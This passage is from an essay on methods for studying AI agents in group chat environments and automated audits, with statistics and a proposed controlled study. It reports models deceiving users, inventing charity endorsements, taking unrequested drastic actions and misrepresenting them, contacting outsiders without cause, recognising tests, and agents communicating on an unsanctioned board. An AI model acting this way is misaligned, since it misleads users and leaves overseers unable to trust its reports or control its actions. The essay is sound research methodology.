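4. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 characteristics, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

In Petri's first large test, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models with five auditors, for a total of 555 conversations per model. Setting up a new test often takes a researcher only a few minutes. The AI Village is far more expensive and produces only one history, whereas Petri can repeat a scenario. *AuditBench* (2026), for example, ran each of 106 seeds three times per model.

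Such audits can find recurring traits. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score for deceiving users without being prompted to, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the best overall safety results. Several models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders even when the company in the scenario was only dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) found that GPT models rarely took drastic actions nobody had asked for. Grok 4 sometimes took such actions and misrepresented them when questioned.

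Some of the same models behaved differently in the AI Village. Gemini 2.5 Pro's outreach emails were truthful, while Sonnet 4.5's were not. Petri's more extreme scenarios may tempt Gemini to deceive in ways that promoting a website doesn't. Or the group may have encouraged Sonnet's false claims, although Sonnet also made some without an example to copy.

Petri could help decide between these explanations. A seed could give Sonnet 4.5 the charity's rejection and ask it to write to the next charity. A researcher could run it a hundred times with the other agents' messages and a hundred times without them. If the false endorsement appeared equally often, the researcher wouldn't need the group to explain it. But nobody would have thought to write this seed before the Village, and Anthropic says Petri still relies on people for good hypotheses.

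### What an auditor can't reach

Audits are short. Those in *AuditBench* lasted up to 15 turns, and *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) stopped each audit after 30 auditor turns. An agent in the AI Village usually takes more actions than that before it first updates its memory file, so an audit this long will probably miss anything that builds up over several rewrites of the file. It could also miss slower group processes. For example, Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents expanded a 200-word constitution to nearly 10,000 words.

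An auditor also can't reproduce a group of different models. Petri 2.0 added seeds about collusion between agents, but in a simulated group the auditor writes the other agents' messages, so the audit tests how the target responds to one model's idea of how the others would behave. It may not show that a real companion would have been as stubborn as Claude Haiku or as easily led as GPT-4.1 nano.

The auditor also has its own habits. Petri's auditors used the word "philosophical" 112 times as often as real users did, and "consciousness" 107 times as often. Some of the excess probably comes from the seeds, many of which concern AI. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, conversations about a model's nature were among those that caused drift, so an auditor may cause some of the drift it is supposed to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts,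 so a model can confuse itself with another participant even when there are only two. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which calls Petri a multi-agent scaffold, reports that an auditor's results can depend on the background material it receives.

Target models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, which reduced explicit signs of recognition by a median of 47% in Claude models. But the changes hid some opportunities to misbehave so well that the models missed them. Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that can use a model's real system prompt and scaffold. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that the results will be seen as neutral. The AI Village has the problem of recognition too, since its later agents often assumed that they were in a simulation.

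A group of models can produce behaviour that nobody wrote into a scenario, even when researchers aren't looking for it. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, although they were meant to be isolated from each other.

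## Limits of the method and how to design a stronger study

Most of the famous incidents in multi-model chat environments happened once. One run is enough to prove that a behaviour can occur, but it gives almost no idea of how often the behaviour would occur if somebody started again. A standard way to put a range on such a rate is the 95% Wilson interval. If a behaviour appears in a share p of n runs, the limits of the interval are

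(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

When every run shows the behaviour, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). For a single run, that is 1/4.84, or 21%.

| Observation | Observed rate | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| One run out of one | 100% | 21–100% |
| Three runs out of five | 60% | 23–88% |
| Four out of five (meditative endings at a late OLMo checkpoint) | 80% | 38–96% |
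| 64 out of 200 (spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4.1) | 32% | 26–39% |

Five conversations per model, the number in the catalogue of attractor states, are enough to distinguish a habit that appears in all five (a plausible true rate of 57–100%) from one that appears in none (0–43%), but not much else.

For most incidents, even these ranges are too optimistic, because the calculation is valid only if nobody picked the run for its outcome. People wrote about the AI Village's imaginary contact list because it happened, and if the agents had invented a venue instead, they would have written about that.

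### Why 1,000 messages are not 1,000 observations

An environment that runs for months produces a huge number of messages, but many of them may not be independent observations. Once Gemini 2.5 Pro has written in its memory file that its computer is broken, the next hundred complaints may all stem from that note. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives an example from network engineering, in which a million data packets from one simulation run are one experimental unit observed a million times. Counting them as separate units is a mistake that statisticians call pseudoreplication.

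The number of independent messages that would carry the same information is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation).

The correlation is the share of all variation that comes from differences between runs. It is 0 if messages from the same run are no more alike than messages from different runs, and 1 if all messages within a run are the same. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses this measure to separate differences between tasks from an agent's inconsistency on a single task.

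The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n messages are independent, the variance of their average is the variance of a single message divided by n. If every pair of messages has the same positive correlation, the covariance between them increases that variance by a factor of 1 + (n − 1) × correlation. Dividing n by this factor gives the equivalent number of independent messages.

With a correlation of 0.2, it matters a great deal how a researcher divides up the same 1,000 messages:

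| Source of the 1,000 messages | Calculation | Equivalent independent messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 1,000 | 1,000 / 200.8 | 5 |
| 10 runs of 100 | 10 × 100 / 20.8 | 48 |
| 100 runs of 10 | 100 × 10 / 2.8 | 357 |

Extending the single run to a million messages wouldn't help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, and measuring the real value requires more than one run. The safest approach is therefore to summarise each run by one number and compare those numbers. These limits don't apply to questions about the run itself, such as how many emails the Village's Claude agents sent, which a researcher can answer by counting them.

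Separate runs can also have too much in common. Someone who starts 200 conversations with the same prompt learns a lot about that prompt but little about others. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) points out that the experimental unit depends on the question, so it is the prompt when comparing prompts and the model when comparing models.

### Talking to others or just writing more

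*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) tested what conversation does to copies of one model. Each run had eight copies of a Qwen model in two separate groups. Each group received a different private brief on how to divide a budget. The copies talked for 30 rounds, and before and after, they answered a ten-question personality test unrelated to budgets.

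The table gives the average change in the answers, summed over five traits. One scenario was about a community grant and the other was about a programme for retraining workers.

| What the copies received | Community grant | Worker retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Brief and 30 rounds of conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Brief and the same number of private writing steps | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
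| Neither | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Conversation roughly doubled the change seen with the brief alone. But writing in private produced about three-quarters of that increase, and the remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). A solo control therefore has to write about as much as the agents in the group do. If it answers only once, the researcher may attribute the effect of writing more to the conversation. Copies that received nothing also changed their answers by about a point when asked again (last row), so some of the change in the other conditions may not come from the brief, the writing or the conversation, though that row has only three runs per scenario.

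The paper's title overstates its evidence. Eight agents can all change without changing in the same way, and the measured correlation between agents in one run was only −0.08 to 0.13. At the upper end of that range, eight agents provide about as much information as four independent ones. Treating the whole run as one observation is still sensible, because the researcher can't know in advance where in the range a new environment will fall.

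Some of Zheng and colleagues' comparisons also had only three runs on each side. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so even the most lopsided result gives p = 0.10 in the exact test they used. With five runs on each side, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which simulates an online forum, calls dependence on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work and uses 30 runs with different random seeds.

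### Wording and format

More runs don't help if the scaffold produces the behaviour every time. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, includes reruns of five experiments. In one of them, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they came across fake news. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

Any change of wording can affect a model, so the researchers also rephrased both prompts without changing their meaning. The gap shrank from 23 to 16 points. Someone who suspects that a group chat's format affects behaviour, as in the dispute over Claude's "Human" tag, could similarly test the suspected change and, separately, an irrelevant change of similar size. If both have the same effect, the behaviour depends on small details of presentation.

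The audit covers simulations meant to study human society, so some of its requirements do not apply here. For example, a researcher studying how copies of Claude behave together has no reason to give them diverse backgrounds. But in either kind of study, it is a problem to instruct the models to show the behaviour being studied, or to give them a tool that suggests it, like the arson tool in Emergence World.

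### Striking transcripts and helpful observers

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming AI systems with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The story became famous, but nobody had counted how often such combinations would turn up by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the signs were mostly repeated requests for food and that trainers had unknowingly prompted the right ones.

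In a large log, it is easy to mistake rare replies for typical behaviour. A reply that a model writes once in 10,000 messages will appear about ten times in 100,000, enough for a popular series of screenshots. Audiences also reward entertaining output. One donor wrote on Manifund that Act I was "too good of a content generator to not donate to it".

Choosing examples by a fixed rule greatly reduces cherry-picking. For their case study, Zheng and colleagues took the run closest to the average and then the agent closest to that run's average. A researcher can still publish the strangest exchange, as long as they print a randomly chosen one and a count of similar exchanges next to it.

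Observers' interventions are harder to correct for because they usually come when something interesting is happening. Tekofsky writes that from July to September 2025 the Village's organisers set goals but otherwise intervened only when agents seemed to give up or hit insurmountable technical problems. As a result, nobody knows what Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done if left to complain for another month. The organisers also retired o3 after it had spread made-up information for months, so part of the group's improvement in late 2025 may have come from removing its least reliable member.

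A study should at least log every intervention, which is impossible on Moltbook because owners steer their agents in private. In harmless cases, a researcher could copy the run when somebody wants to help and intervene in only one copy.

### Labels that claim too much

Summerfield and colleagues point out that deception requires an agent to make a false statement while keeping an accurate representation of the facts to itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first claim about Heifer International probably doesn't qualify, because the model had already recast the refusal as a review of the tool in its reasoning.

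A human-like label usually implies predictions that a plain description doesn't, and researchers can test them. If Gemini "despaired", it should also give up on text-only tasks. If it only wrote that the interface was broken after failed clicks, it should work normally on those tasks. Summerfield and colleagues also suggest retelling a scenario with a harmless story. For example, if a model wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down, researchers could give it similarly conflicting instructions about choosing between two desserts. It may waver just as much, which would make the original behaviour less alarming.

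### Models as judges

No team can read every message, so researchers often have another model label them. *The PIMMUR Principles* used six models to judge whether each study's prompts steered the agents too much. Overall, they flagged 50.6% of the prompts, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. A researcher who had used either one alone would have reported a very different estimate of how common the problem is in the field.

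The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with a human verdict on 33 simulations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The values ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, with a mean of 0.49. If both sides flag about half of the prompts, a kappa of 0.49 means they agree on about three in four, compared with two in four by chance.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that judges favoured their own developer's models when judging whether a conversation came from a test or from real use. Which model had written the conversation mattered more. It explained 11% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as the most like real use. Deleting the names from a transcript therefore doesn't make the judging blind, because the model's style remains.

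Two people can check a judge by labelling a random sample without knowing the model or the condition. The study should report how often the judge agrees with them separately for each model, since a judge that mislabels only Gemini's output will create a false difference between Gemini and the others.

### Models that suspect a test

Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each was a test. Given one random test transcript and one random non-test transcript, the models would rate the test as more test-like in 76 to 89% of cases. The newest model in each closed-source family was the best in that family at this task. However, классifying other conversations when asked is different from suspecting a test during one's own. Summerfield and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier study of this type.

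Researchers who search a model's written reasoning for suspicion will find only part of it. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports clear signs of suspicion in 5.1% of the full texts of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and 2.6% of the summaries that outsiders usually see. The Village's organisers read summaries when they looked for intentions to deceive, so they may have missed some.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated suspicion had little effect on the behaviour of open reasoning models, while Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about a test made covert actions less frequent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment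 of a model because it seemed to recognise the evaluation.

Models may be less likely to guess a study's purpose in open-ended environments. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that models shown the instructions of the 576 studies guessed the purpose correctly 65% of the time. Yet its percentages for open-ended agent societies imply that seven of the eight that could be scored passed this check. A model that doesn't guess the hypothesis may still doubt that the situation is real. In the Village, Gemini 3 Pro gave the correct date in its reasoning and added "in this simulation". If an agent writes this in the chat, the others read it, so one suspicious agent can affect the whole run.

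A simple way to test whether a habit arises because the models suspect the chat is simulated is to tell them at the start of half of the runs that everything is simulated. If the habit is equally common in both halves, suspicion probably doesn't explain it.

### Transcripts that train the next model

ampdot wanted curated conversations from Act I "that encourage human-AI cooperation" to reach the training data of future models. The idea is reasonable. Developers train base models on text from the web, and a model that has read many conversations in which people and AIs work well together may continue new ones in the same manner.

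If later models cooperate in a group chat, it is hard to tell why. They may have a general tendency to cooperate, or they may be continuing a kind of text they have seen before. The same problem applies to well-known odd behaviours, and Andy Ayrey deliberately trained Truth Terminal on such material. Curated conversations also leave out the failures.

Some evidence suggests that even descriptions of tests can change results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which training on invented documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer, although the models never mentioned being tested. But Claude's spiritual bliss disappeared from later models after it became famous, so publicising a habit doesn't guarantee that it will persist.

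To test whether published transcripts affect how later models behave, a researcher could train one copy of an open model on the transcripts and another on the same amount of ordinary chat, then put both in the same environment. Comparing models from before and after publication wouldn't isolate the effect, because much else changes between generations. To limit the effect, researchers can mark their files with a unique string so that developers can filter them out, and keep some scenarios private.

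### Models that disappear

A study can also become impossible to repeat because its models are no longer available. The Village keeps the memory files of retired agents so that they can return, but the files are of little use once the developer withdraws the model. Researchers can no longer repeat the work behind Act I's most interesting claim because Claude 3 Opus has been withdrawn from general developer access.

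Sometimes the model changes during a study. Zheng and colleagues used one DeepSeek model name for the runs with conversation and another for the runs without it, and didn't record the exact versions. Their DeepSeek comparison may therefore reflect a change of model as well as the conversation. Including at least one model whose weights the researchers can store protects that model's results from such changes. For the other models, running all conditions in random order over the same few days spreads the effect of any unannounced update across the conditions.

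### A study of the model and its company

The Village's false endorsements are a good subject for a controlled study because a reader can check them against the record. Suppose an agent called the writer promotes a free web tool to ten charities by email, while a colleague helps it plan and keep notes. The emails go to a simulated inbox, so nobody outside is misled, and every charity politely declines. Each run counts as positive if at least one email claims an endorsement that nobody gave, and negative otherwise.

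Two agents are enough to start with, because one other agent produced most of the effect in Xu and colleagues' tests. Claude and Gemini are natural choices, since the Village's Claude agents invented endorsements and Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't.

| Writer | Colleague | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | None, but private notes of the same length | Claude's own tendency |
| Gemini | None, but private notes of the same length | Gemini's own tendency |
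| Claude | Claude | Baseline with company |
| Claude | Gemini | Same writer, one model swapped |
| Gemini | Gemini | Baseline with company |
| Gemini | Claude | Same writer, one model swapped |
| Claude | Script that reports each refusal correctly | Baseline for the script |
| Claude | Same script with one false endorsement | Effect of reading a single false claim |

The researchers would write seven scenarios, each with a different tool and different charities, and run each ten times per condition with fixed prompts and settings. They would save the exact input and output of every call, the model version, all errors and any intervention. Such logs would have quickly settled arguments like the one over the Village's missing spreadsheet.

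For the coding, a program would extract every sentence about a charity's opinion, and a model would restate each one in plain words to hide the writer's style. Two people who don't know the condition would then compare the restatements with the record and check a sample of them against the originals.

Before the first run, the researchers would publish the five comparisons they plan to make and the result they expect from each. They would compare Claude alone with Gemini alone, Claude alone with Claude in company, the two colleagues separately for each writer, and the two scripts. Based on the Village's record, they might expect Claude to invent endorsements even when alone.

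With about 70 runs per condition, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%. This assumes a threshold of p < 0.01 for each of the five comparisons, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5% at most. Eight conditions would take 560 runs and, with ten messages each from the writer and the colleague per run, at most about 11,000 model replies. Detecting a rise from 30% to 45% would take about 255 runs per condition. If the colleague's effect varies a lot between scenarios, adding scenarios would help more than repeating the same seven.

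| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Claude invents endorsements about equally often alone and with either colleague, and Gemini rarely does | The habit belongs to the model |
| Claude rarely does so alone but often with either colleague | Company brings out the habit, whichever model provides it |
| Claude does so mainly with another Claude | The habit depends on the combination |
| Gemini does so with Claude but not with Gemini | The habit spreads from Claude |
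| The false line in the script raises the rate | Reading the claim is enough, so a one-on-one test could reproduce the effect |
| Nobody does so in any condition | The habit needed something else in the Village, such as months of notes, or newer models have lost it |

"About equally often" is imprecise, because if two conditions both come out at 30%, the true difference could still be around 15 points in either direction. Two further conditions of 70 runs each would repeat the pair of Claudes. One would use a different message format, and the other would add an opening sentence stating that the charities are simulated. This would bring the total to 700 runs.

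The study would miss anything that takes months to develop. To partly address this, researchers could start some runs with a real memory file from the Village and others with the same file minus its notes about past successes.

### When exploratory work is enough

People who run open-ended chats can reply that their goal is to find hypotheses, and they do find them. Janus and others had posted about Claude's mystical conversations before Anthropic counted 200 of them, and Anthropic would have been less likely to do so without those posts.

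Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, and that early publication is sometimes justified when models change every few months. But they object that a single case isn't enough to show what kind of behaviour it is. A tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and we can only tell which by observing repeated calls.

The defence holds if a study claims only that something can happen and shows readers the full exchange that led to it. It fails when a study uses the same observations to support a rate, a ranking of models or a cause, as Emergence AI did when it concluded from one agent's thefts that Claude agents turn coercive. Testing the original claim requires new runs, because the transcripts that suggested it will naturally fit it. The defence also weakens if no test follows, and Act I's list of findings has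 gone untested since 2024.

Some decisions have to be made before anyone can run a test. When the Village's organisers discovered the false emails, they told the agents to stop writing to strangers. One documented case justified that rule, since it had few drawbacks and the people receiving the emails had never agreed to take part. But the case couldn't show whether another copy of Claude, working alone, would have sent the same emails.
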